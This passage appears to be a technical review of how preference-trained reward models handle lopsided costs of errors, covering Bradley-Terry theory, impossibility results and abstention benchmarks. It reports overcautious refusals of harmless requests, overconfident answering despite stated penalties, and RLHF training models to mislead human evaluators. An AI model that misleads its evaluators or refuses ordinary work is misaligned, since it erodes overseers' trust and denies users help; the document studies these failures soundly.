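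Stopping training early also limits the reward gap. The training update for a pair is proportional to $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, so if training acts directly on one gap, raising it from 0 to $g$ takes time proportional to $e^{g} + g - 1$. Reaching 9.9 takes about 130 times as long as reaching 5. The size of a large gap may therefore depend more on when the developer stopped training than on the raters' judgments.

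The network's generalization does recover some information about the size of reward gaps. Kaufmann and colleagues measured the correlation between the sizes of the true and learned gaps on synthetic data with known rewards. With standard Bradley-Terry training, the correlation was clearly above zero, even when the simulated raters made no errors. This qualifies the argument from rankings, which treats each response as unrelated to the others. But a positive correlation is a much weaker result than the correct ratio, and the synthetic data did not centre on a rare response 99 times worse than the rest.

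### What the frequencies measure

Even exact frequencies would measure how reliably raters tell two responses apart, not how much the difference matters. Bradley-Terry would still give the same gap to Whitfill and Slocum's two examples, a typo and dangerous medical advice. The less serious mistake can even get the larger gap. If 99% of raters notice a typo, the gap is 4.6. If a misplaced decimal point in a dose is harder to spot and only 60% choose the correct version, the gap is 0.4, so the reward model would weight the typo about 11 times as heavily.

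The two quantities coincide if raters err less when more is at stake, in exactly the way the logistic formula requires. Skalse and colleagues stress that their positive result depends heavily on this precise form of noise and on infinite data. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, add that a developer would have to know the form of the noise in advance, and that the usual assumptions about it are mostly impossible to check. In Whitfill and Slocum's data, the amounts people said they would pay for better responses did not follow the distribution that Bradley-Terry implies.

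When AI models write the pairs, the gap may have no connection with anyone's judgement of harm. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two sources, the learned reward is

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that each source writes the response. This is a reasonable approximation for the Olmo 3 pairs in which a large model wrote the preferred response and a small one the rejected response. Say the large model gives the correct dose 95% of the time, declines 4% and errs 1%, while the figures for the small model are 50%, 10% and 40%. The rewards are then 0.64, −0.92 and −3.69, which implies a cost ratio of 1.8 and a threshold of 64%. If the drug were ten times as dangerous, these numbers would not change.

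### Two impossibility results

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm, however clever, can extract the costs from the same labels in every case. In their setting, a developer chooses among the assistants that training can produce. The developer's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which is equivalent to ranking assistants by their total reward across prompts. The data are any finite number of error-free labels, each showing which of two responses to a prompt is better. No algorithm that sees only these labels can find the best available assistant for every possible preference and every possible set of assistants.

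Two assistants are enough for the proof. Suppose one gives a correct dose but leaves a typo in an email, while the other gives a dangerous dose but writes a clean email. One developer cares more about the dose and another, implausibly, cares more about the typo. Both developers agree on which response is better for each prompt, so their datasets are identical. Any algorithm must therefore give them the same assistant, which will be the worse of the two for one developer.

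The same is true of the thousand drug questions. An assistant that answers all of them and gets 950 right wins 950 of the 1,000 comparisons against one that always declines. It wins that many at every cost ratio, although it is the better assistant only when the ratio is below 19.

The theorem matters only because no available assistant is best on every prompt. If training could produce one that both gave the correct dose and wrote a clean email, the labels would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that trade-offs between prompts are common. They tracked the loss on each of 100 validation examples during a DPO run, and for 27% of them it rose above its initial value even though the overall loss fell.

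To work out how bad the outcome can be, Zhao and colleagues treat a pretrained model as a fixed collection of $m$ strategies for answering questions, and later training as learning which strategy to use where. The model sorts questions into internal categories, and there are far more questions than categories or strategies, so it cannot pick the ideal strategy for each question. Raters can make unlimited, error-free comparisons of the strategies' responses to any question. Even so, for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there are payoffs for which the best achievable average is higher than the one actually achieved by a factor of order $\sqrt{m}$.

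Their proof borrows from voting theory, with questions as voters and strategies as candidates. Take 100 strategies and divide the questions into ten equal groups that the model can't tell apart. Each group has a different top-ranked strategy, but the remaining strategies are in the same order for every group. The algorithm sets how often to use each strategy based on these rankings. It must use at least one of the ten top-ranked strategies no more than 10% of the time. Suppose that strategy is worth nearly 1 to the group that ranks it first, the other strategies are worth almost nothing to that group, and every strategy is worth about 0.01 to the other groups. These payoffs are consistent with all the rankings. The algorithm's average is at most about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, whereas always using the neglected strategy would average 0.109, nearly six times as much. With 10,000 strategies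 and 100 groups, the factor is about 51.

A companion theorem assumes that raters make mistakes at rates that carry information about the payoffs. They choose a response worth $u_1$ over one worth $u_2$ with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$, which is Bradley-Terry with the payoffs entering directly instead of through an exponential. Although the algorithm has more information than before, the worst-case factor grows to order $m$ because the payoffs for each question no longer have to add up to 1, so some questions can matter far more than others. Payoffs of 0.9 and 0.1 produce a 90% win rate, and so do payoffs of 0.009 and 0.001, so even exact win rates are not enough to determine which questions matter more.

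With the usual exponential form, those two pairs would have win rates of 69% and 50.2%, and a developer could tell from the frequencies which pair mattered. But a developer can't tell from the labels which form raters follow, because the direct form with payoff $u$ is identical to the exponential form with reward $\log u$. A reward model trained on raters who follow the direct form would fit perfectly and learn the logarithm of the payoff. An assistant that maximises the average logarithm may make different choices from one that maximises the average payoff.

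### How much the worst case matters

Both results show that each algorithm fails for some payoffs, but not how often it fails for ordinary ones. A reward model starts out as a language model trained on a lot of text about overdoses, so it might penalise dose errors heavily even though no label requires it to. The theorems don't rule this out. But if the penalty were far too small, nothing in the labels would correct it.

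Zhao and colleagues' factors also need careful interpretation when some errors are much worse than others, because they are ratios of payoffs that cannot be negative. A small factor can correspond to a serious loss, and a large factor doesn't necessarily involve a catastrophe. In the drug example, the payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1 are 0 for a wrong answer, 0.99 for declining and 1 for a correct answer. Always answering averages 0.95 and always declining averages 0.99. The ratio is only 1.04, but the difference of 0.04 is four times what a correct answer gains over declining.

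The paper's account of which strategies lose applies better here. It borrows the term "compromise candidate" for a strategy that is seldom the best on any single question but has the highest total. Declining to answer is an extreme case, since a correct answer always beats it. The paper reports a similar pattern in mathematical reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Pro judged pairs of correct solutions, one of which went back to check or revise its steps. With standard instructions, it chose the solution without backtracking 78% of the time on one set of problems. On another set, it chose the solution without backtracking 52% of the time and the one with backtracking 41% of the time. Because both solutions were correct, the comparisons showed the tedium of backtracking but not its benefit. The experiment used a single AI judge and a small set of problems, but the mechanism does not depend on either.

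The results also assume that the algorithm gets no information about size. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss within a constant factor if it also receives a few numerical values. The number of values it needs grows only as the square of $\log m$.

### Comparisons between gambles

Binary labels can reveal the cost ratio if raters compare gambles, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's choices between gambles determine their utilities, up to the choice of zero and unit. Skalse and colleagues extend this result to reward learning. They prove that error-free comparisons between gambles determine the relative sizes of the rewards, which comparisons between the outcomes themselves do not.

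For the drug question, a developer could ask raters to choose between a refusal and an answer with a stated chance of being correct. If a rater prefers the refusal at 98% and the answer at 99.5%, the threshold rule puts that rater's cost ratio between 49 and 199. Two of these labels are enough to bound the ratio, which tens of thousands of ordinary comparisons could not do. A developer who then assumes a ratio of 99 loses at most 1 point on any question. This method requires raters who can think clearly about the difference between 98% and 99.5%.

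A rater's preferences between gambles on a single prompt don't determine how much that prompt matters relative to others. In Whitfill and Slocum's proof, the two developers agree about gambles between responses to the same prompt and disagree only about how much each prompt matters. To settle that, a rater would have to compare, for example, a 1% chance of a dangerous dose in one conversation with a guaranteed typo in another.

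The labels also depend on whether raters think they are judging outcomes or decisions, a distinction that Knox and colleagues draw. In their example, a rater who judges decisions prefers the risky action if the possible win is worth more than 10, even when the action happens to lose, and prefers the safe action if the win is worth less. A win of 11 therefore produces different labels from a win of 9, which removes the ambiguity. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how the developer asks.

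Many ordinary comparisons are already gambles, because the rater isn't sure whether the dose is right. A rater who is 95% sure the dose is right and still prefers "Ask your pharmacist" must have a cost ratio above 19. But the dataset records the choice and not the rater's confidence, and a rater with a cost ratio of 2 who was only 60% sure would have produced the same label.

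## What happens when raters cannot see the harm, or it falls on a few people?

Suppose raters look up every dose in a reference book, so they always know whether an answer is right. The reward model doesn't have the book and cannot distinguish a correct dose from a wrong one, so it has to give both the same score. It then learns the same thing no matter how much more harm a wrong dose does than other mistakes.

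The following derivation is this reference's own. Let a confident answer be correct with probability $p$. Raters prefer a correct answer to declining, and declining to a wrong answer. When they compare an answer with a refusal, the answer therefore wins with probability $p$. Putting that win rate into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

$$r(\text{answer}) - r(\text{decline}) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This gap is positive whenever $p$ exceeds one half. Training therefore favours answering whenever confidence exceeds 50%, whatever the cost ratio $L$, but that threshold is right only when $L = 1$. Comparing correct answers with wrong ones doesn't help, because the reward model gives both the same score whichever one the rater picks.

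In the drug example, $p$ is 0.95 and the learned gap is $\log 19$, or 2.9 in favour of answering, although declining is better. The penalty for drifting from the starting model weakens the push towards answering but doesn't reverse it. Training multiplies the odds of answering by $19^{1/\beta}$, which is 19 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 6 trillion when $\beta$ is 0.1. Even if the reward model can pick out the 100 questions that the assistant gets right half the time, it learns a gap of zero for them, so training doesn't discourage answering.

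### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects raters' choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. Examples include the reference book, a rater's identity and the criterion a rater applies. In the paper's model, response $a$ has utility $u(a,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context, and a rater in context $z$ picks the response with the higher utility. The data show only the average of these choices over all contexts.

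Their main theorem assumes that the reward model has unlimited data, that raters compare every pair of responses equally often, and that the model can give each response any score. Such a model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating another response from the pool. This follows because, at the minimum of the loss without regularization, the model's predicted wins for each response add up to that response's actual wins. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the response with more actual wins must have the higher score. With only two responses, this is a majority vote, which explains the threshold of one half.

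A second result explains what happens to severe harms. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big]$$

where $F_z(u)$ is the share of the pool with utility below $u$ in context $z$, counting ties as half. Expected utility would average $u(a,z)$ itself. The Borda count replaces each utility with its percentile, which compresses the extremes. A wrong dose comes last in the pool whether it is worth −1 or −99.

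The learned threshold then depends on which other responses are in the pool. Suppose a share $w$ of the pool is vague replies that raters always rank below declining but above a wrong dose. Answering has a higher Borda count than declining only when $p > (1+w)/2$. If half the pool is vague replies, the threshold is 75%. A 99% threshold would require vague replies to make up 98% of the pool.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that this dependence on the pool also affects DPO. They estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. For 306 questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top choice. The effect persists even with unlimited comparisons.

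Compression shrinks large gains as well as large losses, so it does not always make an assistant reckless. In one example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, option A is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. Option B is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 1, and option C is always worth 2. A has the highest expected utility and wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. But B beats C 90% of the time, which gives B the highest Borda count, 0.60 against 0.57 for A. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving less weight to extreme utilities can be an advantage, since catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

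### When the ranking is right

Hidden context makes each response's utility deviate from its average. The learned ranking still matches expected utility if these deviations are independent, follow the same distribution for every response, and can differ from one another by small amounts. Ordinary lapses in judgement may come close to meeting these conditions, but the drug question does not, because declining is always worth 0 while an answer is worth either +1 or −99.

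Another reassuring case is when one response is preferred to the other in every context. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that, given unlimited data, the reward model then ranks the preferred response higher. This protects against a response that is worse in every context, but not against a confident answer that is usually right and sometimes wrong.

No algorithm can always recover expected utility from the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two responses. One is always worth 0. The other is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1 in one scenario, and 1 or −3 in another. It wins half its comparisons in both scenarios, but its average is +1 in the first and −1 in the second. Disagreement does not always supply the missing information about size. The earlier impossibility results concerned a single consistent rater, but Shirali and colleagues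 extend the negative result to raters whose choices are random, as in Bradley-Terry, provided that there are at least two types of user and the labels are anonymous.

### When the harm falls on a few people

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most users have high incomes and would rather see something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the students who needed the money.

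Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point by reading about the grant and 20% gain 99. Users gain 19 points on average when the answer mentions the grant, but that answer loses 80% of comparisons, so its learned reward is 1.4 lower than that of the answer without it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over deep support.

The drug question takes the same form if a dose is right for 95% of patients and dangerous for the 5% with poor kidney function. If patients rate an answer recommending that dose according to their own interests, it wins 95% of comparisons with a refusal, although no rater has made a mistake. If the developer recruits only raters with healthy kidneys, it wins every comparison.

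Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analyze how much average utility a method can lose in this way. They assume that each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model based on that user's own utilities, which range from 0 to 1. A number $k$ sets how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. If each user supplies one comparison, then for large $k$ every method has cases in which it achieves only about $2/k$ of the best possible average. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of responses that no rival beats more than half the time, never does substantially worse than this. RLHF can do much worse, especially when it must stay close to the starting model. But the Nash method would still answer the drug question, because answering beats declining in 95% of comparisons.

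Recording who gave each label can help when the hidden context is a difference between raters. Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of labels from the same person are enough for an approximate correction to DPO. If every type of user compares every pair of responses, developers can recover the average reward exactly by using only the comparisons on which all types agree. In a test with three simulated types of user, this method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

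Lopsided costs make it extremely rare for all types of patient to agree. If 19 of 20 types have a reward gap of 1 in favour of the answer and one has a gap of 99 against it, the gaps add up to 80 in favour of declining. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, all 20 types would choose declining only about once in 70 billion comparisons, and they would all choose the answer even less often. Shirali and colleagues also suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but win rates would be almost 100% long before a gap reached 99, so they couldn't be used to measure a gap that large.

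A reward model with more pharmacological knowledge could tell a correct dose from a wrong one, which would remove that piece of hidden context. But *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) argues that finer distinctions can also expose disagreements that no set of scores fits. Suppose the pooled raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. A reward model that treats A and C as the same response never encounters this cycle, but one that separates them cannot satisfy all three preferences. In experiments on three real preference datasets, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Such disagreements are a bigger problem for questions of taste than for questions about doses, which a reference book can settle.

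### Predicting a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible rewards for each response instead of a single score. One version predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the other assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values. Both learn from ordinary comparisons by maximizing the probability of the recorded choices. A developer can then rank responses by a low quantile, such as the value the reward falls below only 1% of the time.

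They tested this in 2023 on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The prompts tended to reveal which criterion applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion. They then trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs, each with a safe response and a harmful one to a jailbreak, a prompt written to trick an assistant into misbehaving.

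| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten-value model, combined data, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-value model, combined data, ranked by 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model made the harmful choice on 47 pairs. The quantile rule reduced that to 25, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by two percentage points. The improvement came from the rule, since the same model did worse than the standard one when it ranked responses by their mean score. The version with a mean and variance lowered the rate of harmful choices less, to 20.3%. The researchers tested only the reward models, on a small test set, and did not train an assistant with them.

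In the drug example, the quantile rule can produce the right threshold. If the model learns that an answer is worse than declining 5% of the time, the answer's 0.01 quantile is below the value of declining, so declining ranks higher. Answering ranks higher only when the chance of a mistake is below 1%. But the developer sets that 1% by choosing the quantile. A cost ratio of 9 would require the 0.1 quantile, and the developer can't tell from the labels which one to use. Optimizing the worst outcomes during training, a remedy discussed later, requires a similar choice.

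The model also has to learn which response varies in value. If an answer beats a refusal in 95% of comparisons, either one could be varying while the other stays fixed. If the model attributes the variation to the refusal, the 0.01 quantile favours answering. Comparisons with other responses can show which one varies. For example, if a vague reply always loses to the refusal but sometimes beats the answer, the answer is the one that varies.

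### Raters who miss the error

So far the raters have known whether an answer was correct. Suppose they instead mistake a share $m$ of wrong answers for correct ones. An answer then beats a refusal with probability $p + (1-p)m$, and training favours answering when

$$p > \frac{1/2 - m}{1 - m}$$

| Wrong answers that raters mistake for correct | Training favours answering above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
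| 11% | 44% |
| 36% | 22% |
| 47% | 6% |
| more than 50% | any confidence |

Raters who also reject some correct answers would push the first four thresholds up.

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 members of the public 15 chatbot replies about common health problems, five of which were inaccurate. Only 11% of participants thought the least believed of the five, about heartburn, was accurate, but 36% accepted one about a headache with visual disturbance. The study was exploratory, and the authors decided which replies were accurate without checking with a clinician. In an earlier study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), doctors judged the accuracy of the AI answers. Across its experiments, 300 participants rated the AI answers that the doctors considered low in accuracy about as highly as answers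 written by doctors, and often said they would follow these low-accuracy answers.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story. RLHF raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 41% to 65% in one experiment and from 47% to 70% in another, while the model's accuracy hardly changed.

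That increase is disputed. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found that the reward models never received the story, so they could reward an argument for being persuasive but not for being correct. The assistant, too, usually saw too little of the story to answer. When the critics supplied the full story in one of the experiments and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the exploitation did not return. They did not repeat the human evaluations, and their criticism mostly does not apply to the error rates from before RLHF. The original set-up resembles the case of the missing reference book, because the reward model lacked the information that made an answer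 right or wrong.

More time and better tools reduce such mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) measured agreement with human-verified labels on preferences that had an objective basis. People without AI tools agreed 81% of the time, a language model alone 75%, and people working with a language model and retrieved examples 93%. Errors can remain even in checked data. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that earlier annotators had marked as factually consistent, using a language model to suggest possible errors, and found inconsistencies in 128. At a cost ratio of 99, the right decision can depend on a single percentage point of accuracy, so even labels that are 93% reliable are not accurate enough to settle it.

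### A preference for confident wording

Reward models can also penalise an assistant for admitting doubt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them near the top of a public leaderboard, on questions with known answers. It compared plain answers with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

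Part of this bias is easy to remove. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's internal activations that separated hedged from plain answers, and subtracted it. Afterwards, the models tended to prefer plain answers on questions they could rank correctly and hedged answers on those they could not, while average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. This change in preferences suggests that the reward models already had some information about which answers were likely to be right, but the preference for plain wording had obscured it. However, the experiment did not include outright refusals, and a hedged answer that gives the wrong dose can still harm a patient who follows it.

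The evidence that human readers share this preference is weaker. Denecke and Gabarron found that tone had little influence, partly because participants thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. Accuracy mattered far more, and participants trusted inaccurate replies about two points less on a seven-point scale. The study did not vary tone independently of accuracy and disclaimers, so it cannot rule out a moderate effect of tone.

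## Do today's assistants adjust to the cost of being wrong?

Ordinary comparisons do not force a reward model to learn how much worse one mistake is than another, but an assistant might still learn this from its pretraining text or from the prompt. The simplest check is to tell the assistant the penalty for a wrong answer and see whether it declines to answer more often as the penalty grows.

### Stating the penalty

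*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* reports such a test, called RiskEval, on ten models including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "ABSTAIN" and minus $\lambda$ for a mistake, and asked the model to state its confidence as a number. The researchers varied $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100, which moves the confidence threshold for answering from 9% to 99%, but never told the models the threshold. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (extremely hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems).

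The models barely changed how often they abstained over this thousandfold range. They answered nearly everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were wrong most of the time. Their stated confidence also stayed flat, as it should, since a larger penalty doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. Adding an instruction to use that confidence in deciding whether to abstain changed almost nothing.

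The researchers then decided for each model whether to answer or abstain, by applying the optimal threshold to the model's stated confidence. The table gives results for six of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are normalized utilities, meaning points per question divided by $1 + \lambda$. Always abstaining scores 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Own decisions | Threshold rule |
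|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The rule raised normalized utility by 0.31 to 0.69 across the ten models, but every model still scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. At a cost ratio of 99, a normalized utility of −0.17 is a loss of 17 points per question. The rule fails here because the models were badly overconfident. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence, for example, was off by about 50 percentage points on average. GPT-5-nano probably came closest to zero because its stated confidence seldom passed the threshold, so it answered few questions.

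On GPQA Diamond, where calibration was much better, the rule raised the scores of three of the ten models to just above zero (0.002 to 0.007) at the same penalties. These gains are small partly because even a perfect set of answers scores only 0.01 at a penalty of 99. On GSM8K there was little room for improvement, and GPT-5-nano did slightly worse under the rule because its confidence in its answers was too low.

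### Confidence does affect the decision

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, present good evidence that a model's confidence is related to whether it answers, contrary to one reading of RiskEval. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on separate questions. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. Low confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or the other predictors they tried.

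To test whether confidence affects abstention, they altered the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the activations for 25 high-confidence trials, subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence trials, and added or subtracted the resulting vector while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to changes in confidence and a quarter to changes in how the model turned confidence into a choice.

 

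The vector may partly encode a tendency to abstain, rather than confidence alone, because the researchers chose the trials by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstain option. They steered only one model, but the association between confidence and abstention held in all four.

These findings are compatible with RiskEval because a decision to answer depends on both confidence and a cutoff. A model can consistently compare its confidence with a cutoff but fail to raise the cutoff when the penalty rises. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, a cutoff that would suit a cost ratio of 3.3. When allowed to abstain, it got 30.0% of the questions right and 13.4% wrong. At a cost ratio of 99, that is a loss of 13 points per question, compared with 35 when it had to answer every question. The prompt urged caution but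 didn't mention a penalty, so GPT-4o had no reason to use a 99% cutoff.

In their last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues stated the cutoff in the prompt, varying it from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, and abstention rose with it. The prompt also gave instructions to estimate the probability of being right, compare it with the cutoff, and then answer or abstain. The models in RiskEval had to work out the cutoff from the penalty, and that extra step may explain some of the difference in results.

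The models followed the procedure loosely, even though it was spelled out. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it abstained half the time even though the stated cutoff was only 46%. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the cutoff reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best. They left a Llama model out of the analysis because it had abstained only 4% of the time in the earlier round.

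Some models fail to adjust even when they are told the threshold and don't have to calculate it from a penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested this on twelve versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, though abstention had little room to rise. Without the line, the same increase in the threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt supplied the probability that their answer was correct.

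Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond to supplied probabilities, but they abstained on their own answers only about 3 points more often. The paper also describes an earlier case study in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Stronger models therefore seem to adjust in the right direction when given an explicit threshold, but not by enough.

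### When the model has to judge the stakes

People who ask about a drug dose don't state a penalty for a wrong answer. UtilityBench, a test by Lei and colleagues, is closer to this situation because how serious an error is depends on the question and isn't stated in the prompt. Half of its 15,000 questions have checkable answers and come from 17 existing datasets in areas such as medicine, law and coding. The other half, which an assistant should decline to answer, come from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of questions with missing information, false premises or no known answer. One example gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without giving her weight.

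To set the costs, Lei and colleagues showed language models four questions at a time and asked for which one a wrong answer would do the most harm, and for which the least. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these choices, giving each question a score $\eta_i$, and converted the score into a cost:

$$L_i = 2\exp(\eta_i - \operatorname{median}\eta)$$

The median penalty for a wrong answer is 2, with a range of 0.07 to 105 across questions. A correct answer or a justified refusal scores 1, and the penalty for refusing an answerable question is 2.

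There is some support for the ordering of these costs. Twenty-five graduate students judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way, and the rank correlation between their ordering and the models' was 0.71. There is much less support for the sizes of the costs, because the scores reflect how consistently judges pick one error as worse than another. Treating that agreement as magnitude is the same mistake that affects reward models. If the scores were half as spread out, the largest cost would be about 14, and if they were twice as spread out, it would be about 5,500. Neither change would affect the ordering or the correlation with the students. Lei and colleagues defend the exponential as the natural reading of a Bradley-Terry score and acknowledge that the median of 2 is a modelling choice.

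With the chosen numbers, most of the test is also unlike the drug example. On an answerable question of median cost, a wrong answer is no worse than a refusal, so answering is the better choice at any level of confidence. Only the question with the highest cost requires 97% confidence to justify answering.

### More accurate models, no better judgement

Lei and colleagues score each model with UtilityAUC. They rank the model's responses by a score such as its confidence, keep the top $k$, replace the rest with refusals, and calculate the average utility. They repeat this for every $k$, from none of the responses to all of them, and plot the averages as a curve. UtilityAUC is the area under that curve, rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 is the best. A heavily penalized mistake lowers UtilityAUC most when it ranks near the top, because it is then kept at most values of $k$.

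For the main comparison, however, they had no confidence scores and ranked every answer equally, above every refusal. Their formula then reduces, before rescaling, to

$$U_{\text{refuse}} + \left(1 - \frac{a}{2}\right)G$$

where $U_{\text{refuse}}$ is the average utility of refusing everything, $G$ is the model's average gain over that, and $a$ is the share of questions it answers. A model that answers 43% of the questions keeps 79% of its gain, while one that answers 67% keeps 66%. Two models with the same average utility can therefore get different scores, and the metric is not a plain measure of how well off users would be.

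Lei and colleagues tested 20 models, with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. Four of them show the pattern:

| Model | Answerable questions correct | Correct refusals | Questions answered | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 42.7% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9% | 86.6% | 51.9% | 0.813 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 53.2% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 67.4% | 0.730 |

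GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate of the 20 models on answerable questions but scored slightly below the older GPT-5 and well below Gemini 3.6 Flash. A model can be both accurate and restrained, since Gemini 3 Flash came within about three points of Sol's accuracy and correctly refused far more often. The ranking is fairly stable when the penalty for an unnecessary refusal is between 0.5 and 4, but it changes substantially from 16 upwards, where Sol's tendency to answer becomes an advantage.

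The comparison across subject areas is the most direct evidence on whether models adjust to costs. Lei and colleagues ranked the areas by average cost and found that losses from unnecessary refusals did not rise with it for either Sol or Gemini 3.6 Flash. They conclude that each model has a broadly stable tendency to answer or refuse, which suits some areas better than others. Gemini declined even harmless requests, such as to define hearsay or to say what two drinks had in common when the prompt described both as cocktails. Sol recommended propranolol for a woman with trembling hands although the question gave no diagnosis.

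### Prompts and reasoning

All 20 models in that comparison received the same hint, to answer only if they had enough information and were confident, with no mention of consequences. Lei and colleagues gave four of the models a different instruction, to first assess the real-world consequences of a wrong answer and be more cautious when these were serious. The table shows the change in UtilityAUC relative to no instruction.

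| Model | Hint to refuse when unsure | Instruction to weigh consequences |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.122 | +0.144 |
| MiMo V2.5 | +0.127 | +0.103 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.069 | +0.012 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | +0.105 | +0.004 |

Thinking about consequences beat the plain hint for only one model. The experiment doesn't show whether the others misjudged the stakes or judged them correctly and failed to act on them. In a separate comparison on 3,000 questions, ranking the same responses by the models' stated confidence raised UtilityAUC by about 0.03 to 0.065. As in RiskEval, the models reported useful information about their uncertainty but did not fully act on it when choosing whether to answer or refuse.

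More reasoning did not reliably help either. When Lei and colleagues switched on reasoning in four models, accuracy on answerable questions rose by 7 to 18 points, but correct refusals fell by 9 to 24 points. UtilityAUC rose by about 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Luna, barely changed for two models and fell by 0.057 for MiMo V2.5.

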